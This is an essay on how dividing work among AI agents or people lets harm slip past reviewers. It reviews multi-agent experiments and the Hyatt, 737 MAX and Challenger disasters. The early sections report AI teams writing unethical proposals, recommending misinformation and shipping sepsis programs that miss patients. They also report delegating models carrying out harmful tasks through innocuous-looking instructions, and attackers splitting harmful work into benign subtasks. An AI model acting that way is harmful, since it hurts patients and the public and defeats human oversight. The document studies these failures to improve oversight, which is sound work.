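On the consultancy and sepsis tasks, single agents scored about the same with either model, but teams did better with Opus 4.5 and nearly matched the single agents. Better training of an individual model can therefore carry over to a team. The averages hide a few Opus 4.5 teams that still wrote very unethical proposals on the car plant and election tasks.

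On the news task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap between them stayed the same. Even so, a team of Opus 4.5 agents recommended less misinformation than a single Opus 4.1 agent did. Someone choosing a system might reasonably care more about that comparison than about the gap.

OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap between teams and single agents, but the reasons are not entirely reassuring. Single GPT-4.1 agents already wrote unethical proposals, so teams had little room to do worse. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails or formatted them wrongly, and their teams did worse on business than single agents. Neither model had learned Claude's principles, so Shen and colleagues also scored them on six criteria from OpenAI's published rules for its models. They again found a difference on only some tasks, including lending. It is not known how closely OpenAI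 trains these models to follow the rules.

Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and some with none, and found that structure had only a slight effect on ethics. The share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered much more. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) found a larger effect of structure in simulated governments, where agents played institutions such as a treasury or a parliament. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 10% of runs included rule-breaking or abuse when authority and oversight were widely shared, compared with 80% under another arrangement. Structure may matter more when agents hold power over money and over one another than when they are writing a report. The government simulations had no single-agent version, so they cannot show whether dividing authority made matters worse.

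All 12 original tasks contain a conflict between profit and ethics, so the results do not show how often teams cause harm in ordinary work. The requests were also much shorter and simpler than real projects. An enforcement case is only a rough guide to what is wrong.

### Nobody ran the finished program

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a November follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured what the earlier transcripts had only illustrated. The researchers used five Claude models and gave each team a project manager and eight coders. The manager split the program into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another.

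In their version of the sepsis task, the program had to decide whether to treat or discharge each of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. That budget pays for at most 14 treatments, so even a perfect program that kept to it would let half of the sepsis patients die. Meeting the 95% target meant catching 27 of the 28 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to give up.

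The table shows how many percentage points lower teams scored than single agents. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

| Model | Gap on sepsis | Gap on news |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news. Its sepsis gap was 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. A developer who had tested it only on news recommendation would not have discovered the sepsis gap. The results also weaken the hope that Opus 4.5 had raised, because two later models in the same series show a large gap on sepsis. However, the two studies organised their teams differently, and they found sepsis gaps of different sizes even with the same model,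 Opus 4.1.

The sepsis score also has a weakness, because a program that treats everybody catches every case and scores 100%, yet would be of little use to a hospital. In the earlier study, many single agents built something close to this. Their high scores show caution more than skill, but caution was defensible because a missed case was fatal.

To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read every transcript and answer three questions. Did any agent run the finished program on real data? Did any agent see that the program was harming people? Did any agent that saw this try to fix it? These questions come close to separating whether anyone can see a harm from whether anyone takes responsibility for it.

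Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program and to discover harm. When a Mythos Preview team discovered that its sepsis program was missing patients, it was also less likely than a single agent to try to fix it. Averaged across the models, an agent noticed harm in only 27% of team runs on sepsis and 7% on news. Every coder could open the shared files and run the whole program, but checking it was not part of anyone's subtask.

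On sepsis, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempts at repair, the gap fell to 4 points, so these three behaviours account statistically for most of it. On news, the same comparison reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10. Something else must explain most of that gap, perhaps the fixed safeguards that single agents tended to build into their programs. Even the sepsis result is a correlation, because testing was not randomly assigned, and teams that tested may have been more careful in other ways too.

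### Giving one agent the job

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to bring the teams back to the level of a single agent, but many obvious remedies did not work reliably. Having agents review one another's work, giving every coder a dedicated reviewer, and having the manager review everything all failed to close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. On sepsis, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system was not enough, nor was having coders report their concerns to the manager.

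Making one coder the safety lead worked better. This agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any coder's files. The researchers also tried having the manager write safety requirements for all the coders before dividing up the work. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points, with a single agent's score for comparison.

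| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Document and lead together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent in place of the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. On the sepsis task, a lead made the team much more likely to test the program and fix the problems it found. The document did not increase testing, but it appears to have made each coder's own decisions more cautious by restoring the global constraint to each piece of the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy, though on the news task it did not fully offset the effect of dividing the work.

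Like the sunbathers whom the radio's owner asked for help, the safety lead had been asked to keep watch. It could also run the finished program and see the results, and it had the authority to change them. The lending director at the hypothetical bank had the authority but no way to see the harm. A team whose safety lead saw only summaries might benefit much less from having one.

On the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead with authority over the whole team produced proposals that scored higher than a single agent's. Most of the other models had smaller gaps on these tasks to begin with. All of these results come from Claude models, so it is unclear whether a safety lead would help teams built on other companies' models.

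A separate experiment from September 2026 tested whether agents become more careful when they expect to be held responsible for what others do. It used six models and 49 tasks that were harmful from the start, so a safe agent should have refused them or removed the harmful part. Each model worked first alone and then as a pair, in which one agent (the principal) handed a piece of work to another (the subordinate). A language model judged the results.

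DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 30.6% of the tasks when working alone and 77.6% when working as a pair. The rate also rose for GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen, and stayed roughly the same for Kimi. It fell from 20.4% to 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, mainly because the subordinate refused almost everything it received. Delegating work can therefore make a model more or less dangerous, and one cannot tell which from how the model behaves when working alone.

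The researchers then warned the principal that it would be held responsible for whatever its subordinate did. With DeepSeek, the principal passed on a harmful instruction in 6.1% of tasks, down from 65.3%, and the pair carried out 22.4% of tasks in full, down from 77.6%. With GPT-5, the share carried out in full rose from 36.7% to 53.1%, or from 18 tasks to 26. Chance may explain part of that rise, but the warning did not make the pair safer.

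In GPT-5's results before the warning, the judge classed the principal's instruction as harmful in only 2.0% of the tasks, but the finished work served the harmful purpose in more than a third of them. In most of those cases, a reviewer who read only the instruction would have had little reason to object.

Two other remedies had mixed results. When the principal was no longer under pressure to perform well, DeepSeek's rate of full execution fell to 46.9%, but GPT-5's rose slightly to 40.8%. Giving the subordinate its own safety instructions reduced DeepSeek's rate only to 67.3% and hardly changed GPT-5's. A warning in a prompt is very different from legal liability, which falls on people and organisations.

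None of these agents divided the work to defeat a safeguard, but attackers have also spread harmful work across harmless-looking subtasks, as Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

### What a person checking one piece would have seen

None of these experiments had people check individual pieces of the work. The people who rated consultancy proposals read each one in full, using a checklist of ethical concerns. Their ratings suggest that ordinary readers can recognise harm in a short plan when they see all of it and are asked to look for it. Task decomposition, however, is meant for work too long or too difficult to read this way.

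Human reviewers would probably have caught some of the failures even if they had seen only one piece of the work. The lending proposal included a step that picked out customers in low-income areas, which would make a reviewer who knew anything about the history of lending suspicious. The failure in the news program would have been harder to catch, because the ranking code looks wrong only to someone who knows what the list is for. The one in the sepsis program might have been harder still. Suppose one coder writes the part that scores each patient's risk, and another writes the part that treats everyone who scores above 0.7. Whether 0.7 is a safe threshold depends on the scores that sepsis patients usually get, and a reviewer of the second part would not see those scores.

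AI reviewers approved work too readily in these teams, but this is weak evidence about whether people would. A human reviewer may know things that the subtask leaves out, and has a reputation to protect. But people also get tired, and hospital staff often treat a second check as a formality. These experiments cannot show which influences would be stronger.

The teams also divided their work to build something, and nobody planned the pieces to be easy to check. An overseer designing the pieces for human review could include the limits on the whole task in every subtask, as the safety document did, and have someone test the finished program. The failures in these experiments are therefore best understood as what happens without these precautions.

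Researchers could fairly easily use the recorded runs to test human reviewers. They could take the programs and proposals from both good and bad runs and split each into its original pieces. Some people would each approve or reject one piece, and others would judge the whole in the same total time. The good runs are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect. If people approved the README and the ranking code separately but rejected the finished news program, the researchers would have found emergent harm that gets past human reviewers. They could then give some of the piece reviewers the original instructions to see whether knowing the purpose of the whole is enough to reveal the mistake.

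## Three engineering disasters in which the work was divided

Until someone runs such a test, accident inquiries provide some of the best evidence about people who check parts of a dangerous whole. Official investigators can spend months working out who designed which part, what each check covered and who knew about the hazard. They did this after walkways collapsed at a Kansas City hotel in 1981, after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, and after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

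### A connection that nobody calculated

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel, which had been open for about a year, and killed 114 people. The walkways had hung from the roof on steel rods, one directly above the other, at the second and fourth floors. Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues examined the wreckage for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) and published *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982). According to NIST (2011), they concluded that the connections between the rods and the walkways' beams were too weak, and that the failure probably began at the fourth floor.

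The structural engineers worked for G.C.E. International. Its president, Jack Gillum, was the engineer of record, the licensed engineer who puts a professional seal on the drawings. Daniel Duncan ran the project from day to day. Havens Steel Company made the steelwork. It turned the engineers' drawings into more detailed shop drawings, which G.C.E. was supposed to review.

The facts set out in the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988) show that neither firm worked out whether the connection could hold the walkway. A steel company can look up a simple connection in a manual, but this one needed an engineer's calculations, and if it failed the walkway would come down. By custom, an engineer could still leave the design to the steel company, and signalled this by the way he drew the connection. Duncan testified that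 he had meant Havens to design it. However, his final drawings left out loads that he had noted on his preliminary sketches, and they showed the connection as if its design were finished, which Havens assumed it was.

According to *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, the design changed in January and February 1979, in exchanges that Havens and the engineers later disputed. In the original design, each of six rods ran from the roof down through both walkways. Havens proposed splitting each rod into two, one running from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and the other from that beam to the second floor.

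Suppose each walkway puts a load of P on each of its six connections. With one continuous rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam holds up only the fourth-floor walkway, so it carries P. The second-floor walkway hangs from the same rod further down, and its weight goes up the rod without passing through the fourth-floor beam. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam. Its weight passes through that beam to reach the upper rod, so the nut under the beam carries both loads, or 2P.

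| Part | Load with one continuous rod | Load with two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod above the fourth floor | 2P | 2P |
| Fourth-floor connection | P | 2P |
| Rod between the floors | P | P |
| Second-floor connection | P | P |

It is as if two people were hanging from a rope, one above the other, and the lower one let go and grabbed the upper one's ankles. The rope would carry the same weight, but the upper person's hands would have to hold twice as much. The rods did not break, and anyone who checked only the rods would have found no difference.

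The two walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds. If each weighed half of that and the rods carried all the weight, each of the 12 connections would have held about 11,800 pounds in the original design. After the change, each fourth-floor connection would have held about 23,700 pounds. The actual loads were probably lower because the buildings at either end would have supported some of the weight, but the change still doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections.

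*The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) cites an estimate that the original connection could carry only 60% of what the local building code required. Doubling the load would have cut this to about 30%. The harm was therefore only partly emergent. A reviewer who calculated the strength of the original connection should have rejected it, even without knowing about any change to the rods. But the original design might never have collapsed, since the connection held up two walkways for a year and could presumably have held up one.

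Several people had a chance to notice. Havens had engineers who could have done the calculation. Duncan approved the change and assured the architect that the connection was safe, but he had not checked it. A technician at G.C.E. compared sizes and materials in the shop drawings, although the firm's policy called for a detailed review of connections like this one. The architect asked for a review of the atrium's design, but Gillum did not carry one out.

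### The engineer of record

After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found Duncan and Gillum grossly negligent, and the licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's. Gillum argued on appeal that engineers customarily rely on the steel company to design such connections. The court rejected this argument because, under Missouri's statute, an engineer who sealed the plans became responsible for the whole engineering project, including the connections, "whether he in fact designs them himself or not". As Rechtien reads the ruling, the engineer remained legally responsible for the connections even if Havens customarily did the practical work.

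This rule largely prevents the problem of many hands, because one named person answers for all the engineering on a building, however many firms contribute. The judges held Gillum responsible and upheld the discipline against him without having to decide which firm should have designed the connection or whether each of his failings had caused the collapse.

The rule was already law when the walkways fell, and it did not prevent the disaster. Gillum had accepted responsibility by using his seal, but he had not reviewed the drawing or made sure anybody else had, and he later denied that the responsibility was his. Such a rule can make people more careful only if they believe it applies to them.

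It would also be unfair to someone who had no way to find the fault. Gillum could have found it, because he was an expert, he had the drawings, and the fatal change takes a few lines of arithmetic to check. The lending director at the hypothetical bank is in a much worse position. For the rule to work as well in other fields, the person who signs needs to be able to inspect all of the work.

### MCAS and the people who each knew part of it

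Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a faulty sensor caused automatic software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing needed MCAS because it had fitted larger engines to an old design. To keep the engines clear of the ground, it mounted them higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise when the plane was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. If this angle, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep, the wings lose lift. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

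The most detailed account of the 737 MAX's development is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it from interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Boeing disputes parts of their account.

At first, MCAS could act only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, as in fast, sharp manoeuvres that airline pilots hardly ever make. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the delivered version activated on a high angle-of-attack reading when the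 pilot was flying manually with the flaps up. MCAS took that reading from one sensor at a time, so one broken sensor could now set it off in ordinary flight.

The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation separately. If the pilot corrected the stabiliser and the sensor still read high, MCAS moved it again five seconds later. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations if the pilot did nothing to counter them. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The purchasing agent that Kurady and colleagues imagined overspent in much the same way, through purchases that were each within the limit.

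Boeing had to rate how dangerous an unwanted activation of MCAS would be, and a high enough rating would have required extra protection, such as a second sensor. It chose "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and follow a procedure they already knew. It tested this by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would and observing how pilots responded. The test left out the broken sensor, which on a real flight would also shake the captain's control column and trigger warnings about airspeed and altitude, so pilots would have to work out which problem to deal with first.

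Boeing repeated the assessment after the 2016 redesign and kept the rating. In the terms of assume-guarantee contracts, the design was acceptable on the assumption that pilots would respond within about four seconds, but nobody had shown that they could do so with several alarms going off.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's engineers recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee found no sign that anyone told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

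### How the review of MCAS came apart

The FAA allows some Boeing employees to approve work on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to the company. The documents on MCAS belonged to two separate plans. The FAA had kept the main safety analysis in each plan, but it handed both over to Boeing in the last three months or so before it certified the plane in March 2017.

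A panel of US and foreign aviation officials, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later reviewed the process. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments that went to "disconnected groups", which made the system's implications hard to recognise. Some of the certification documents did not mention that MCAS now worked at low speeds. FAA staff wrote or received 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

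Two events on 30 March 2016 show how poorly the groups shared information. In the morning, the MAX programme's leaders approved the more powerful version of MCAS. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

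Commercial aims also affected what Boeing told the FAA. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An employee who approved work on the FAA's behalf agreed. Boeing says it repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA, described it as new, and explained many times that its range had grown. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed MCAS, and says it is hard to know whether the omissions were deceptive or just poor judgement. Either way, the division of work does not fully explain why the FAA's understanding of MCAS was so incomplete.

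Some engineers came close to seeing the hazard. In December 2015, one asked by email whether the MCAS implementation left them "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor were faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong. Someone else wrote that a pilot might end up fighting MCAS, but did not consider this a safety problem. Participants in a meeting then decided that this did not require a software redesign.

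The facts that together made MCAS dangerous were therefore known inside Boeing, but not to everyone who relied on them.

| Fact | Some of those who knew | Some of those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | Engineers working on MCAS | The chief project engineer |
| It could activate repeatedly | Engineers and pilots who discussed the 2016 test flight | The chief project engineer |
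| It could now act at low speed | The leaders who approved the redesign | The FAA official who agreed to remove it from the manual |
| A test pilot had needed over ten seconds | Engineers, and at least four employees who could approve work for the FAA | The FAA, the airlines and the two leaders of the programme |

The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, was responsible for the plane's design, testing and certification, and he approved MCAS. But no engineers reported to him directly. He told the committee's staff that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". Like the lending director, he had the authority to approve the whole but lacked the facts that would have revealed the danger. Unlike the director, he could have asked people in his own company for those facts.

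Even a crew that had survived the fault did not pass on everything it had learned. The day before the Indonesian crash, other pilots flew the same plane with the same sensor error. They worked out that something was moving the stabiliser, switched off its electric motor and landed safely. The captain then told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light. The NTSB's description of his report does not mention the stabiliser.

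Responsibility for the crashes has fallen mostly on Boeing. The company admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of one victim (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial when the judge dropped it at the Justice Department's request, even though he disagreed with the decision (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). Prosecutors tried only one individual over the MAX, the chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

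Of the three cases, this one comes closest to the strict version of the problem of many hands, but that does not mean nobody was at fault. A jury in a fraud trial does not decide whether an engineer should have asked more questions, and the committee's staff identified several people who dismissed or withheld something important. But each person had only some of the facts, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the whole disaster.

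### A warning that stopped one level too low

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, traced the accident to a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. The morning was very cold, and the rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint against hot gas failed.

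Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract and vouched for the boosters before each flight. Officials above Marshall made the final decision to launch and relied on Marshall to tell them about any serious problem with the boosters.

In this case people did see the hazard. Six months before the accident, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo that the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by telephone that NASA should not launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest on any previous flight. They expected the O-rings to be below freezing by morning.

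Marshall's managers challenged the engineers' evidence. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. During it, one executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend the launch, although the engineers still objected. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice-president in Utah signed it.

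The managers at Marshall did not mention the argument to the officials who made the final decision. They considered it a matter for their own level and thought that Thiokol had settled it. The officials did not know that Marshall had formally restricted launches because of damage to the O-rings, or that a Marshall manager had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this gradual acceptance of a known fault the normalisation of deviance. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

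Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its engineers felt they had to prove the boosters would fail, which their evidence could not do. The flight at 53°F had the worst leak of hot gas past an O-ring, but another flight had leaked at 75°F (24°C). Someone who looked only at the flights with damage could reasonably doubt that temperature mattered.

The pattern became much clearer when the Commission added the flights without damage. O-rings showed heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about one in 300. This calculation was made with hindsight about what to look for. Still, the records existed on the evening of the call, and nobody,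 including the engineers who had seen the danger, had combined them into evidence that might have persuaded the managers.

Nobody faced criminal charges. Several managers retired or moved to other jobs, and Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees without accepting legal liability. Unlike at the Hyatt, no one person had put a seal on the whole shuttle. Many people had signed for parts of it, and those who gave the final approval had not heard the objection.

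### Seeing and owning in the three cases

The three disasters differ in what would probably have prevented them. At the Hyatt, a clear assignment might have been enough. If either firm had known that the connection was its job, one of its engineers could have found the weakness with a routine calculation. At Boeing, an assignment alone would have helped less, because Teal was already responsible for the design but lacked the facts. A simulator test with a broken sensor and all its alarms would have been more useful, because it would have tested the pieces together before a real flight did. At NASA, the people who were most worried needed a way to bypass managers who considered the matter closed and reach the people who could stop the launch.

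A sensible response to one disaster could therefore do almost nothing to prevent another. An engineer of record for Challenger would have needed to hear about the telephone call. Showing every Thiokol engineer the complete shuttle plans would not have helped, because they already knew about the cold and could not stop the countdown.

In all three cases, something also changed after people had become comfortable with one part of the work. Havens split the rods, Boeing strengthened MCAS, and the weather turned colder than on any earlier flight. The insurer in Kurady and colleagues' example made a similar mistake when it didn't repeat a check after its figures changed. But repeating a check is not always enough. Boeing reassessed MCAS after the redesign and again didn't consider a broken sensor.

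These disasters are less pure examples of emergent harm than the bank's lending plan, in which every piece was acceptable by itself. The Hyatt connection was too weak even before anyone changed the rods. Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption about pilots, and Thiokol knew the booster joint was faulty. Better checks of individual pieces might have prevented all three disasters. They are stronger evidence that divided responsibility lets people overlook or tolerate a bad piece than that acceptable pieces can combine into a harmful whole.

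### Hindsight and the choice of cases

One objection is that the fatal link looks clear only because everyone now knows where to look. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. An investigator who searches 600,000 pages after a crash will notice an email about a single sensor. The engineer who sent it was asking one question among many, and the colleagues who dismissed the later concerns about MCAS were experienced and thought they had good reasons.

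The objection is weaker where people wrote down the danger beforehand. Boeing's engineers recorded the word "catastrophic" years before the crashes, Thiokol put its advice against the launch in writing, and G.C.E.'s policy called for a detailed check of connections like the one that failed. These records show that people could recognise the hazards at the time, but not how easily anyone could have picked them out from other concerns that came to nothing. We would also need to know how many similar warnings the same organisations received about parts that never failed.

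The other difficulty is that all three cases were chosen because they ended in disaster. They show that divided work can fail in these ways, but not how often it does. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, with much the same division of work, and airliners have become very safe even though thousands of people design each model.

If 90% of large engineering projects had some confusion about who checks what, and this confusion had no effect on safety, three disasters chosen at random would all involve it about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Finding it in all three would therefore be weak evidence that it caused any of them. The case for a causal link rests on the details, such as a load that each of two firms left the other to check. Estimating how much the confusion adds to the risk would require comparing projects that failed with similar ones that did not.

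## What accident research says about divided safety work

Accident researchers have tried to work out which kinds of system produce disasters. They disagree, so their theories lead to different predictions about AI work that people check in pieces.

### Small failures that meet

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

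Perrow blames two features of the plant, complex interaction and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack and no other way to do the job. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A system with both features will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen, however hard everyone tries to prevent one. Perrow calls such accidents normal, although they are rare, because they are built into the system.

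On this theory, reviewers who check AI work in pieces will catch faults inside the pieces but miss the ways they interact. How much that matters depends on how tightly the pieces are coupled. The bank's lending plan is complex but fairly loosely coupled, since weeks might pass between the approvals and the first loan, and the bank could stop at any point. A team of agents changing a live computer network, each acting on the last one's output within seconds, has both of Perrow's features, complexity and tight coupling. The remedy would be to redesign the work, with fewer shared resources and a pause before anything takes effect.

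Perrow also describes a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling favours central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system. But when a system is complex, only the people close to a strange fault can make sense of it, which favours local control. An organisation can hardly have both at once, and an orchestrator agent with its sub-agents faces the same choice.

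Perrow's theory is more useful for identifying where accidents might happen than for predicting how many there will be. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining scores low on both complexity and tight coupling but has a terrible safety record. Perrow acknowledged that his reasoning might be circular, because a rough idea of how often each industry had accidents may have influenced how complex and tightly coupled he judged it to be.

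Perrow himself says that most disasters are not true system accidents. He excludes Challenger, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. This is an argument for checking pieces. If most disasters involve a bad piece, a reviewer who reliably catches bad pieces will prevent many of them, even without seeing the whole.

### Holes in the defences

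In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, procedures and watchful staff each stop some hazards, but every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through when the holes in all the slices briefly line up.

Some holes come from active failures, such as a nurse misreading a label. Others come from latent conditions, which are decisions by designers and managers, such as leaving a ward short of staff, that can go unnoticed for years. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamp that keeps producing more until someone drains it.

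In divided AI work, the task split can itself be a latent condition. When the manager agents in Shen and colleagues' experiments left the ethical limits out of the subtasks, they weakened every later check, and replacing the coding agents would not have helped. Reason's theory therefore predicts that an overseer who responds to each failure by retraining or replacing one reviewer will keep seeing similar failures.

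The Swiss cheese model can make divided review look safer than it is, though. Each of the bank's four reviewers checked a different piece of the plan, and none checked whether the combined plan would harm customers, so the four approvals provided no defense against that harm.

### Drifting towards the edge

Reason's account gives chance a large role in accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) thought chance had little to do with several of the worst ones. Court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and other accidents convinced him that the organisations involved had moved steadily towards disaster while trying to save money.

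His main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. A shipyard had added heavy equipment to the ship, lorry companies had routinely carried excess loads, and the ferry had taken too many passengers. Managers had also moved it to a port where it needed a different docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. The people making these decisions worked in separate departments and companies and could not see how their choices combined.

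Rasmussen explains the drift by the pressures of everyday work. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers reward the cheaper ones and workers prefer the easier ones, so working methods move towards the limit of what is safe. Often nothing corrects this, because weakening one defence has no visible effect when a system has several. How far one department can safely go also depends on what the others have already done.

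Suppose three teams check the same AI-written software, and each independently misses 10% of serious faults. One fault in 1,000 gets past all three. If one team saves time by checking less and misses 30%, the figure rises only to three in 1,000, and that team may reasonably think the saving is worth it. But if all three teams make the same choice, 27 faults in 1,000 get through, even though no team's change looks reckless by itself.

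Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people tend to use them up. Safety campaigns work only while they last. He preferred to show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it. For the three software teams, that could mean a shared display of how many planted faults have recently got past all the checks.

Standards can also slip because people honestly misread their own experience, which is how Diane Vaughan explains the normalisation of deviance at NASA. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision-making procedure, although she had expected to find managers who had broken the rules. Engineers treated the O-ring problem with a heat-resistant putty, and as the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

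Safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every launch had a one in 25 chance of disaster, 24 launches in a row would still return safely about 38% of the time.

Vaughan's idea got something close to a second test in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, writes that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and that the programme's manager explained, "We were comfortable with it." While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite images of the damage, and managers refused. The faults of particular managers can't easily explain why different people made much the same mistake 17 years after Challenger.

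Dividing the work made this easier. Psych Safety, a guide to workplace research, summarises what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which separate groups held separate information and nobody could put it all together. In divided AI work, a reviewer might see the same minor warning on fifty pieces and learn that none of them caused trouble. The reviewer would then start to ignore the warning, without knowing that the problem it flags becomes dangerous when another piece changes.

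### Safety as a property of the whole

In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part did what its designers had specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they might. The software then switched off the engines, because its programmers had been told that this signal meant the craft had landed.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses this case to separate reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a collection of reliable parts can still be unsafe. An inspector can examine a valve and say how likely it is to work, but has to consider the whole plant to say whether the valve is safe.

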